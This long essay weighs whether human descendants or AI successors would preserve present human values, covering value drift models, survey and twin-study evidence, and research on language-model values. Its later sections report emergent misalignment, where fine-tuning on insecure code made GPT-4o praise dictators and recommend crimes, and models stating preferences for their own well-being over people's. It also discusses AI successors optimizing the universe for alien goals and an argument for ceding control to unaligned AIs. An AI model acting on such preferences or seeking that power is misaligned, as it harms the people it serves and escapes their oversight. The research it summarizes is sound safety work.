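The rare differences are hard to notice in advance. A successor that chose among only a thousand outcomes would usually encounter none of them and so would choose exactly as we would. Over this range, such errors behave like heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. But if we value a few rare outcomes enormously, and the successor's goal includes that value, a hard search will tend to find outcomes that are extremely good for both.

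Under extreme optimization, the average distance between two sets of values matters less than whether a world with nothing we care about could score enormously by the successor's values. Such a world could score enormously for a successor that wants paperclips. It probably couldn't for descendants with a different taste in music, if they also want conscious listeners with lives of their own. But a human who wanted only the feeling of bliss might belong in the same category as the paperclipper, while an AI that wanted people to flourish in a slightly odd sense might not. Carlsmith has complained that picturing every misaligned AI as a paperclipper makes fragility look more plausible than it is. It is unclear how hard an AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty would have to optimize before its choices became terrible.

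### Whether people would agree on reflection

People's present differences in values would matter less if they would want much the same things on reflection. Yudkowsky has often written as if most would. He warned against telling another person that "we are only different optimization processes" and so have nothing to argue about, and said we should keep that description for paperclippers. He wrote that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with us if, fully informed, they would take a pill that made them care about other people, though he allowed that some psychopaths might refuse it.

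Carlsmith calls this kind of convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Some evidence supports it. In the forum discussion *Moral realism*, one participant observes that moral reflection often produces arguments that would have persuaded our former selves, and that we tend to move toward the views of clever people who have thought hard about a question. Another replies that this shows some shared assumptions and methods, but not enough for everyone to reach the same views, and that conformism could explain part of the pattern.

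Population ethics, which asks how many people there should be and how well off they should be, is a difficult case for convergence. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, the total view might favor vast numbers of beings with fairly low welfare, while rival views might favor a small population with very good lives. Under either view, the other's ideal future could fall short of almost all the value that was possible. Philosophers have also proved that no theory can satisfy every one of several principles that seem obvious, so people who think carefully may still disagree about which to give up.

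Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best and also want to bring it about. If there are moral truths, they may be too strange to motivate us, and if there are none, people who start from different places are unlikely to settle on the same very specific values. A commenter on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* similarly argues that rerunning evolution under similar pressures might produce creatures that behaved much like us but whose ideal world we would find almost worthless. The commenter suggests running a simulated evolution twice and checking how much the first run's creatures approve of what the second run's creatures do.

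Whether convergence would also help AIs depends on what causes it. If any good reasoner can discover moral truths and will then act on them, AIs might converge with us too. If people agree because they share feelings such as sympathy and boredom, only minds with similar feelings would converge with us. This would give near descendants an advantage over AIs, but descendants who had edited out those feelings would lose it.

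People may also not need to agree fully if they want one another to get what they want. A mother with unlimited power might build her son the life he chose, even if she thought his choices dull. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that values linked in this way don't diverge even when pushed to extremes. The reader thought this could work only if you picked the right human, because someone else's concern for others might not survive reflection. An AI could have the same concern, and coherent extrapolated volition is roughly an attempt to give it that concern. The AI would still have to get the details right, or it might resemble the AI that grants every wish without safeguards.

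### Wants that have a limit

Many human wants *saturate*, which means that having more of something eventually stops mattering much. If a family of posthumans could get 99 percent of what it wanted from a single galaxy, it would lose little by leaving the other galaxies to people with different values.

Not all values saturate. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives the example of total utilitarianism, which sets no upper limit on value because another happy person always makes the world better. The essay calls a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best one under that view, and *fussy* if not. Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible easygoing view. So saturated wants may leave room for other people's values, but that isn't enough to make a future good by those people's standards.

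Carlsmith asks why, if saturation solves the problem between humans, developers couldn't build AIs whose wants saturate too. Nothing rules this out. An AI that was almost satisfied with one galaxy would have much less reason to risk a war for the rest. But if it could take everything safely, it might still do so for the last 1 percent, and a human with the same wants and no scruples might too.

### Keeping power divided

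People have never had identical values, but they have mostly not had to find out what their neighbors would do with absolute power. Carlsmith therefore suggests that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power. One reader gave the example of a world where everyone wants plenty of food and doesn't care whether anyone else starves. Each person would be a disastrous dictator for everyone else, but they could all agree to build a machine that feeds everyone.

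Another reader argued that adding powerful beings with different values needn't harm us, and compared it to population growth. A growing population reduces each person's share of power, yet few of us would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. A critic replied that ordinary people care about one another to some extent and mostly behave decently when nobody is looking, and that adding more people would be much less attractive if 90 percent of the population were sociopaths. The reader answered, following Adam Smith, that bakers sell us bread out of self-interest, and that even selfish people gain from honest trade and enforceable laws.

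Like Hanson's appeal to law, this offers little comfort about AIs that don't need human customers and can ignore human courts. Carlsmith points out that having many AIs would not help if one wanted staples, another wanted thumbtacks, and none wanted anything good. Those with good values would need at least enough power to protect themselves. The same is true of very powerful human descendants, though they might be more willing to protect weaker people.

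Trade could help even a minority get most of what it wants. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which 10 percent of people, weighted by wealth, want to use computers to create as much good as possible, while the other 90 percent compete for status. The status seekers might spend their money on land on Earth and the best-looking stars, so the altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply. Forethought considers partial moral agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a mostly great future. However, extortion could cancel the gains from trade, since a group could threaten to create something that others abhor. Although few possible futures are great, Forethought thinks it would be a mistake to infer from this that the future's expected value is barely above zero. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common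 because people build them deliberately.

Dividing power therefore helps with both kinds of successor, as long as someone who wants good things has enough power to bargain. It also avoids the extreme test, because nobody gets to arrange the whole universe, although the test might partly remain if each group received its own region and optimized it just as hard.

### Barnett's case for parity

A 2024 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum was about whether human control deserves any preference at all. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) argued that for a total utilitarian it isn't clearly better for future minds to share human preferences. A total utilitarian would care whether those minds are conscious and whether their lives go well. He thinks advanced AIs will probably be conscious, since octopuses seem to be, even though their last common ancestor with humans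 was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He also expects AIs trained on human writing to share many of our moral concepts.

Barnett doesn't think humans set a high standard. Few are utilitarians, most spend their money on themselves and their families, and many would rather preserve wild habitats than reduce the suffering of the animals there. He doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip, if satisfying either makes a conscious being happy. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that he would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who didn't share his exact values.

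Greenblatt replied that most value would come from people who deliberately tried to create it, because they could produce far more of it with the same amount of computing. He expected thoughtful humans to converge substantially toward views like his, and AIs to do so notably less. Even two agents who wanted to create good experiences might disagree about which were best, and one might produce a hundred times less value by the other's standards. Barnett asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to reflect, or to act generously after reflecting. Greenblatt only summarized his view about convergence and did not defend it in detail, so this part of the dispute remained unresolved.

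Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, gave a simpler reason to prefer human control. He imagined a million possible value systems, all expressible in human moral concepts, of which humanity holds a thousand in equal proportions, including his own. An AI aligned with humanity would give his values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI would hold some number *S* of value systems picked at random from the million. The chance that his is among them is *S* in a million, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/*S*, so its expected weight is one in a million whatever *S* is. Human control therefore gives his values a thousand times more expected weight, even though most humans disagree with him.

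Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make us fear the next generation of humans, whose values we don't know either. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural movement 500 or 1,000 years ago, so it could presumably disappear again. Shah agreed that it would be bad if future generations believed, say, that the only glory was in war. But he expected their values to correlate more closely with his than an AI's would, because he shared much more background with them. He thought some humans are utilitarians partly because people feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AIs might lack. When Barnett asked about genetic engineering and brain emulation, Shah said both seemed broadly fine for the same reason. He thought broadly utilitarian values could survive a good deal of change, so he wasn't defending strict fragility.

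The two also seem to have had different AIs in mind. Shah asked what Barnett meant by "unaligned", and said he might well agree with Barnett's position but would call it fairly successful alignment. Barnett answered that he meant the AIs companies would build if alignment researchers quit tomorrow, which engineers would still train to behave in humanlike ways. He compared them to employees, who usually cooperate without sharing all their employer's goals. The case for parity is much less surprising if it concerns AIs that have absorbed a good deal from us, and it gives little reason to welcome an AI that hasn't.

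Shah intended his model to show only why somebody with particular values would dislike a random redraw, and he said that the real loss depends on how closely the new values correlate with the old. Suppose, extending his model, that each human generation passes on 90 percent of its values unchanged and redraws the rest at random from the million. After fifty generations, descendants would still give Shah's values about six times the weight that an unaligned AI would. After a hundred, they would give them only about 3 percent more. The advantage should last longer among descendants who keep human brains, because children with such brains don't draw any of their values at random from so wide a range.

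## How far the values of a human lineage could drift

In the calculation that extended Shah's model, human descendants lost nearly all their advantage over an unaligned AI within a hundred generations. They lost it because each generation replaced a tenth of its values at random and nothing moved later generations back toward the original values. Whether human values really change this way is partly a historical question and partly a biological one.

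### Hanson's random walk

In a 2018 blog post, Hanson wrote that what happens in any region of the universe depends on what the actors there want, how much power they have, and what the universe allows. Most people would like power to go to actors whose values are close to their own, but human values have kept drifting. Hanson thinks their path resembles a random walk, so he sees "no obvious limit" to how far they could go.

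A *random walk* is a path in which each step goes in a random direction, regardless of the earlier steps. Many steps cancel out, so the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. It takes four times as many steps to get twice as far, but the typical distance never stops growing. Whether the walk returns to its start depends on how many dimensions it has. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a grid is certain to return in one or two dimensions. Drift between the political left and right has one dimension, so if it is a random walk, it will eventually reverse. The chance of returning is about 34 percent in three dimensions and about 7 percent in eight. Human values surely differ in more than eight ways, so if they follow a random walk, our descendants are unlikely to return to ours by chance.

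Hanson didn't think AI made value drift much worse. Values drift mostly because new people replace old ones, and he couldn't see why new humans with new values were less of a problem than new AIs with new values. He accepted that AI might speed up the drift, but thought faster drift was worse mainly for people with intermediate discount rates, who care about the future but care less the further away it is. Speed matters less to someone who cares equally about every century, because the drift will happen eventually either way.

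A reader objected that new humans are much more like old ones than AIs would be, and that a software update can change an AI's values. Hanson replied that he was questioning whether humans really are less plastic than AIs. Five years later, in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he still complained that people who expect human descendants to share more of what we value "can't explain much about why".

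The random walk fits badly with Hanson's account of why values change, which is that new circumstances favor new values, as farming favored obedience. Another reader pointed out that *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book, confidently predicts that the values of brain emulations would move toward those of farmers, and that nobody can predict the direction of a random walk. Perhaps Hanson means that circumstances change unpredictably and values follow them, which could look like a random walk over thousands of years. But then values would stop drifting once circumstances stopped changing.

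### What has changed since antiquity

Hanson's historical evidence includes the list of changes he gave Mowshowitz. Besides neglecting gods and elders, in Lantz's paraphrase, modern people no longer respect their family lines, indulge themselves more, and care more about romance than about devotion to family. Many ancient people would also dislike how we command and destroy nature. Hanson gives a similar list on The Jim Rutt Show, saying that people "eagerly change" what they value in work, family, death and relations between countries.

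Mowshowitz thought a society had needed most of the old attitudes to stay prosperous and orderly. Grace suggested more generally that people's values about means change a lot while a core underneath hardly changes, possibly because we are a particular kind of biological creature. A commenter on her post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* gave examples of this core, such as a child's happy laughter, music, stories, spring sunshine on the skin and a good meal.

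Hanson doubts that anyone can separate the core from the means. He said people don't know whether they want profits to be liked or want to be liked to make profits. He also asked how abstract the core is. You might not mind if a song disappeared as long as people still liked hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared as long as they still liked music. You might not even mind losing music if people still enjoyed something complex and difficult that allowed skill and expression. It bothered him that he knew of no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

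Her answer is a good guide for someone deciding what to protect, but we can't use it to determine how much values have changed. That depends on how we describe them, since an ancient Greek's values have vanished if we describe them as a taste for particular hymns but haven't changed if we describe them as a love of music. The survival of the most abstract values isn't very reassuring either, because people who did nothing but stimulate the pleasure centers of their own brains would still be enjoying something.

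According to the notes of a talk in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Hanson acknowledged a case for saying that nothing has changed, since people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter. But he said that changes in laws and mission statements show that values have certainly changed. He added that by "values" people often mean something less stable than the fixed basis for choice that decision theory assumes, such as a faction's position or a symbol to coordinate around. This weakens his evidence, because factions can change their slogans without anyone changing what they want for its own sake.

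The core is unlikely to be a set of rules. When a reader of the 2018 post proposed that people everywhere forbid murder and feel a duty not to let others starve, another answered that humans had obviously escaped any such constraint long ago. Feelings are better candidates. One writer on AI imagines an anthropologist who studied humans 100,000 years ago and noticed empathy, parental instinct and revenge. The anthropologist could have predicted that these would persist, because the brain's reward systems produce them, and would have been right. (The inclusion of revenge is a reminder that not everything in the core is good.)

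The average society of AD 1000 was very different from that of 10,000 BC. Garfinkel, who thinks that biology strongly biases people toward certain values, guesses that the difference would have been less than half as large if technology and the economy had stayed the same. On his account, people became less egalitarian in significant part because they took up farming, not the other way around.

Another participant pointed out, as a counterexample, that for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in southern China, although the climates and crops are fairly similar. Garfinkel agreed that such accidents of culture can matter a great deal and last, as Christianity in Europe and Islam in the Middle East have lasted for more than a thousand years. He still thought technology and economics explain more over very long periods. If he is right, most of the change since the Stone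 Age had a direction, and only the rest resembled a random walk.

### What surveys and twin studies measure

The World Values Survey has asked random samples of adults around the world about their values since 1981. *Worldwide divergence of values* measured how much countries' average answers differed on 40 of the survey's items, and found that the differences grew on 27 of them. The median correlation between date and variation was 0.28, so the trend is real but modest.

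Countries on separate random walks would move apart like this, but so would countries that moved in the same direction at different speeds. The political scientist Christian Welzel calls support for freedom of choice and equal opportunities, for example on divorce and women's work, *emancipative values*. *Emancipating Sexuality* compares these values in 81 to 93 societies using surveys from 1981 to 2008, and reports that surveys from 2011 to 2014 strongly confirm a rising trend. According to *Cultures and Persons*, emancipative values have risen in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. If each nation had been on its own random walk, these values would have fallen in about half of them.

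Welzel also found, in data from 49 nations, that growing wealth and rising emancipative values each predicted the other. This supports Hanson's link between economic change and values, although the influence seems to run both ways and Welzel had to extrapolate to fill in some missing early surveys. We can't tell from these surveys whether there is a limit to how far values can drift, because they cover only about forty years and because people can change their minds about divorce without changing what they want for its own sake.

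Twin studies might seem to give better evidence of a limit. Researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins to estimate a trait's *heritability*, the share of the differences among people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* compared 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs and found a heritability of 29 percent for self-directedness, 38 percent for cooperativeness, and 40 percent for self-transcendence (roughly, a sense of belonging to something larger than yourself). The surroundings that twins share, including their parents, accounted for another 11 to 22 percent of the differences. *The winding roads to adulthood* found an average heritability of 34 percent across traits and outcomes in young adults, and 53 percent for concern about the environment.

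The environment parents provide shapes some of their children's attitudes much more than others. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* found that this environment influenced children's authoritarianism but had a negligible effect on their social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* notes that a shared upbringing usually has only a modest effect on adults, though attitudes may be an exception.

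Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so it does not show how firmly genes hold a value in place. Genes give people two legs, yet the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, because most people who have fewer lost one through injury or disease. Similarly, if a shared brain mechanism made all parents love their children equally, a twin study would have no differences to explain. Highly heritable traits, such as height, can also change when the environment does. Average height rose by about ten centimeters in many countries during the twentieth century, mainly because people ate better and were ill less often.

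*Missing compared to what?*, a critical review of heritability research, describes a similar change of emphasis by a researcher who had helped to show a genetic component in all four personality measures in a large twin study. Twenty-four years later, the researcher wrote that personality gets its structure from "the evolved phenotype", the kind of creature that evolution has produced, and not directly from genes or environment. A limit on drift would depend on structure that all humans share, which studies of how twins differ can't measure.

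### A simple model of drift

How far a lineage's values drift depends heavily on whether anything pulls them back. If each generation moves them 0.1 units in a random direction and nothing pulls them back, their typical distance from ours is 0.1 times the square root of the number of generations. This gives 1 unit after 100 generations and 10 units after 10,000. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows how to measure the distance between two sets of values.

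Now suppose that human nature removes 5 percent of the distance from our values in every generation. The amount removed grows with the distance until it balances the new random steps. If *d* is the typical distance, this happens when *d*² = (0.95*d*)² + 0.1², so *d* levels off at about 0.32 and will still be about that after a million generations.

An AI's values might start 3 units from ours. If they then drifted freely, in steps the same size as ours, their typical distance from our present values would be √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 units, after 100 generations and √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4, after 10,000. Human descendants whose values also drifted freely would typically be 1 unit away after 100 generations and 10 after 10,000. The AI would therefore be about three times as far from us as the humans after 100 generations, but only about 4% farther after 10,000. If something instead held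 each lineage near its own starting point, the AI would stay about 3 units away and the humans about 0.32.

| What a 5% pull holds near its own starting point | Humans after 100 generations | AI after 100 generations | Humans after 10,000 generations | AI after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lineage | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Both lineages | 0.32 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| Only the humans | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 10.4 |
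| Only the AI | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Hanson's argument depends on values drifting freely in both the human and AI lineages. His critics mostly assume that something limits the drift in human values. People much less often discuss the case where only the AI's drift is limited, but it is quite possible, since software can copy itself exactly and, as Bostrom argued, an agent with a definite final goal has a reason to keep it. In that case, after about 900 human generations, our descendants' values would be as far from ours as the AI's are, and further after that.

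Even a weak pull limits the drift. If it removed only 1 percent of the distance in each generation, human values would level off at about 0.71 units, and at 0.1 percent, about 2.2. But larger steps can offset a strong pull. If each generation moved values by 1 unit instead of 0.1, they would drift about 3.2 units away even with a 5 percent pull, slightly further than the AI was at the start. A short distance doesn't guarantee a good future, since extreme optimization can make a small difference in values very harmful.

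### Whether the biological pull would last

The dispute between Hanson and his critics is therefore about what holds human values in place, and whether it would survive the technologies that could make our descendants posthuman. The brain is the obvious candidate for what has held them in place until now. A commenter on Grace's post argued that bringing up children mostly works because the brain's structure and growth limit what they can learn to be. This would also explain a pull against drift, since however far a culture moves, its babies are born with much the same brains as before, and it has to overcome the same resistance in each of them.

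Many Israeli kibbutzim used to have children sleep in communal houses, away from their parents, as part of an attempt to replace the traditional family. The practice had practically died out by the end of the 1990s, partly because parents wanted their children at home. The founders' ideals had lasted for decades, but each new generation of parents still wanted to be near their own children.

An accurate brain emulation would inherit this resistance, but Hanson expects emulations to be at least as plastic as we are, because someone could also modify their brains directly. Gene editing could change the target of this pull without weakening it. If parents edited their children to care less about friendship, biology would hold the grandchildren to that new level as firmly as it holds us to ours. If each generation moved the target a little in a random direction, the target would follow a random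 walk, and values would drift with it without limit.

Heritability helps to estimate how fast selection could change a trait. Animal breeders predict the change in the next generation by multiplying a trait's heritability by how far the chosen parents differ from the population average. Suppose parents were, on average, half a standard deviation less cooperative than the population average. With the Swedish figure of 0.38, their children would average 0.19 standard deviations below the old mean. Ten generations of the same selection would lower the average by 1.9 standard deviations if heritability stayed the same, and the typical person would then be less cooperative than about 97 percent of people today. High heritability therefore allows selection to change human nature quickly, although people often cite it as evidence that human nature is hard to change.

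Parents might change their descendants' values without intending to. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) used a score that adds up the effects of many genetic variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency to worry and become upset. The score was also related to people's values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, and the relation rose and fell like a wave around this circle. Parents who chose embryos hoping for calmer children might therefore also shift what the next generation cares about. The shift would probably be tiny with today's methods, but if most parents made the same choice for many generations, it would continue in the same direction.

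People could use the same technology to protect what they value. A society worried about losing empathy could check every edit for its effect on empathy, and might end up with a stronger pull toward empathy than we have now. But human nature would then limit drift only as long as people chose to let it, and their values would influence that choice.

### Selection as a common pull

Selection might pull AIs and human descendants toward the same values. Hanson told Mowshowitz that if evolutionary pressures are simple and strong enough to have a unique answer, evolution will reach it regardless of origin. Suppose that in each generation of the model, selection moves both lineages 5 percent of the remaining distance toward a point 5 units from us. After 100 generations, both would be about 5 units from us and typically less than half a unit from each other, although they began 3 units apart. Anyone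 who disliked that future would have no reason to prefer that human descendants, rather than AIs, bring it about.

Hanson doesn't expect values to converge on a single outcome. Cities stay where their founders put them, and languages and technical standards long outlast the reasons for choosing them. He thinks someone reasoning from first principles might have predicted a single best organism that floated on the sea and absorbed sunlight, but there is an enormous variety of species. Mowshowitz thought that stronger optimization makes things more alike, and that variety falls sharply wherever humans optimize heavily. Hanson replied that human needs are simple, so people promote whatever is useful to them at the expense of everything else. Wheat fields support both views, because variety disappeared when one powerful species decided what should grow.

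If selection does pull everyone's values the same way, the result might not be terrible. Hanson expects some version of laughter, love, law, markets and language to last because they have functions, and Aaronson thinks the golden rule may be as hard to vary as arithmetic. But how useful these things are depends on how a creature lives. Love for children is much less useful to a program that can copy itself in a second than to animals whose young are helpless for years.

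A reader of the 2018 post similarly argued that even chimpanzees, our closest relatives, seem to have somewhat different values from ours, and that AIs reproduce in a completely different way. The reader asked what would happen if selection led AIs to treat us as we treat wolves or rats. This is a reason to doubt that AIs and biological humans would converge, and also to worry about emulations, which would copy themselves as AIs do. Selection might make emulations' values less like those of biological humans and more like those of the AIs they competed with.

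Hanson has become more worried that selection among human cultures has weakened. *When culture stops evolving* summarizes his view that cultural evolution has worked less and less well over the last three centuries. In his view, most of the world has merged into a single culture, wealth protects people from the consequences of bad customs, and change has come faster than we can adapt to it. He thinks internal changes now move culture away from what helps it survive, and that civilization is drifting back toward a human default that is "lazy, selfish, and myopic".

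This is hard to reconcile with unlimited drift. If people return to a default when selection weakens, something in human nature must be pulling them there, even if the default isn't attractive. The survey evidence also counts against part of Hanson's account, since countries have recently grown further apart on most of the items measured. They could still be much more alike than they were in 1700, and his claim is mainly about that longer period.

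Weak selection might not last, because groups that have more children will tend to replace groups that have fewer. Suppose that 1 percent of a population belongs to a group whose couples raise four children each, while other couples raise an average of 1.5. If all the children stayed in their parents' group, the larger families' group would be a majority in five generations. If half of its children left in every generation, it would stay the same size. In the comments on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, one participant says that Romans who liked their own culture should have wanted to keep Christian culture from replacing it, and that looking at your culture from the outside can show you that it is under threat. Another answers that we would mind the loss only because we value what our culture preserves, and that valuing those things is simply part of belonging to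 it.

### Whether a generation could stop the drift

Technology might also let one generation fix its values permanently. It could edit its children to share them, run copies of itself that never changed, or build an AI to enforce them. In the model, a human lineage that did this after 100 generations would stay about 1 unit from us forever, while an AI that did it at the start would stay 3 units away. So fixing values would keep the human lineage closer to us than the AI, whereas free drift would gradually erase that difference. Aligning AI with people wouldn't be enough to fix their values, because an AI that helped people get whatever they currently wanted would go on helping as their wants drifted, and might make the drift faster.

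Locking in values too early could preserve mistakes. The forum post *A model of value drift* describes a series of generations, each of which can either make an irreversible decision or leave it to the next. Waiting gives later generations more information about the world, but their preferences also drift. The post assumes that the harm from a bad decision grows with the square of the error. If learning and drift are independent, a generation should wait as long as the next one is likely to learn more than it drifts. Suppose one more generation of learning would typically correct an error of 0.2 units, and preferences would drift by 0.1. Waiting then removes 0.04 from the expected harm and adds only 0.01. If learning slowed until it corrected less than 0.1 units per generation, the current generation should decide.

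Hanson opposes fixing values. He told Mowshowitz that creatures whose values could never change would be greatly impoverished and less able to grow into interesting new things. He also pointed out that places that resist change have usually lost out to those that allow it. A generation that wanted to stop the drift would therefore need control of the whole world, or at least enough power to stop anyone else from changing, and Hanson thinks a world government that strong would be very dangerous. He most fears a civilization so worried about strange descendants that it never leaves the solar system.

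Lantz suggests that Hanson and the people who fear AI both worry that a civilization's values could drift into a state they can't drift out of. Hanson fears a world authority that forbids change, and the others fear an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such traps are more worrying if values follow a random walk, because a lineage that drifts for long enough may fall into one even if each step is harmless.

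A commenter on Grace's post wanted to delay significant drift without stopping it forever. The commenter hoped that people would eventually learn to judge in detail which directions of change are good, and thought that learning this deserved more than ten of the next billion years. A million-year delay would take only a thousandth of that time, but people would have to enforce it for about 40,000 generations without their own values drifting.

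## What trained AI systems show about inherited human values

In the drift calculations, an AI's values started 3 units from ours, a number chosen only for illustration. Experiments on language models give some evidence about the actual starting distance and about how easily values move afterwards. They also test the predictions of Hanson, who expects AIs to inherit our values and pass them on to the AIs they help to build, and of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to produce strange drives behind good behavior. Most of the experiments use small or older models, which take little compute to retrain but are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

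### Whether models answer as humans do

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 language models with about 95,000 people who took part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They asked each model 150,000 questions and converted all the answers into scores on ten of Schwartz's values, including benevolence, tradition and power. On their scale, the average distance between humans, which they use as a baseline, is 0.527. The closed commercial models averaged 0.984 from the global human mean, and the open models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.752. Most of the leading models came closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, a type that includes only about one respondent in ten.

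Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most advanced models lie outside the range of human diversity, partly because most models were further from their most similar country than any two countries were from each other. But a country's profile combines many people's answers, and one person who took the survey thousands of times would also be unlike any country, so it is fairer to compare models with individuals. The center of the unusual human type is 0.691 from the global mean, so some of its members must be further away. Claude Opus 4.6 (0.608) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.643) were closer to the mean than that center. A person as far from the mean as GPT-5 (0.974) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.505) would be very unusual.

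This apparent difference of degree is almost the only result the survey could have produced, because it scores every respondent on ten human scales. An AI that wanted only paperclips would still get a score for benevolence, and the results would not show its interest in paperclips.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a more open-ended test. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. From these choices they estimated how much utility each model assigned to each outcome, allowing for random variation. If two outcomes have average utilities μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the model should choose the first with probability Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the first outcome is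 1 unit better on average and both variances are 0.5, this probability is 84 percent.

This formula described large models better than small ones. The largest models contradicted themselves, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1 percent of the sets of three options sampled. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, probably because developers train them on much the same text. AI successors from rival companies might therefore start out with quite similar values.

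Some of the preferences were familiar. Larger models discounted future money in the same uneven way that people do, and tended to give low rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Others were odd. GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ranked its own well-being above a middle-class American's. Many people care more about some nationalities than others, but few would rank them as GPT-4o did.

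Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve in which utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so saving 20 people instead of 10 adds as much as saving 2 million instead of 1 million. On this curve, the ten-to-one ratio means that nationality affected GPT-4o's preferences as much as multiplying the number of people by ten, which is less extreme than the ratio sounds. GPT-4o may also answer that it has no such preference if someone asks it directly. That inconsistency would be serious in a person, but it does sometimes occur in people.

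Both studies measured models' stated preferences. Neither required a model to give up anything to get an outcome it had ranked highly, so the values that guide a model's actions could differ from the preferences it stated.

### How easily a model's values change

Zhang and colleagues also described a situation, such as economic hardship or pressure from superiors, before asking the survey questions. The models' scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily, while those for benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) hardly changed. But in two small models, a suitable prompt shifted six or seven of the ten values, including benevolence.

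Retraining can have a much larger effect. Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 pieces of computer code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave bad answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 that the team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

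Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it in many other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning one of Meta's large Llama models on risky financial data, after which its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction that corresponded to honesty in the original model, and the rate fell to between 21 and 24 percent.

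In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets of this kind and tested them on 3,202 items. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained copies on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, not fine-tuning itself. They also found that models with nearly identical overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They cite earlier work in which training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice led them to make directly harmful recommendations.

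Fine-tuning a model on bad code can make it express admiration for dictators. One explanation is that the model has learned from human text what sort of person gives careless or malicious help, and that fine-tuning makes it act like that person in general. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized model, by giving it the same response twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once with the speaker described as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences in four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would have.

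Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while blocking this shared pattern, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the bad character was available before the bad training began. However, the evidence comes from one model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In Nadaf's runs with code, the security-course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure version, so he did not reproduce the contrast Betley's team found.

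Anthropic offers a similar account of ordinary assistants. It describes a language model as something like an actor or author who can portray a vast range of characters, learned from the real and fictional people in its training data. The assistant that users talk to is one of those characters. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* says that human-like behavior "appears to be the default", and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it. If this is right, it supports Hanson's point about inheritance, though models inherit our bad characters as well as our good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry could still hold, because an actor can play a kind character without being kind.

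Emergent misalignment is some evidence for each side. The resulting characters are recognisably human, since admiring dictators is a human failing. But a month of writing careless code would lead few programmers to admire dictators. A person's childhood, body and many relationships keep their values stable, whereas a model's values can apparently change greatly in a single round of training.

### Whether models pass values to later models

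Hanson's prediction about inheritance requires AIs to pass on values as well as acquire them. Whether they do already matters in practice, because developers often train one model on the output of another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a "teacher" model could pass on a trait through data that seemed unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. They made the teacher favor an animal, had it produce sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student often came to favor the same animal.

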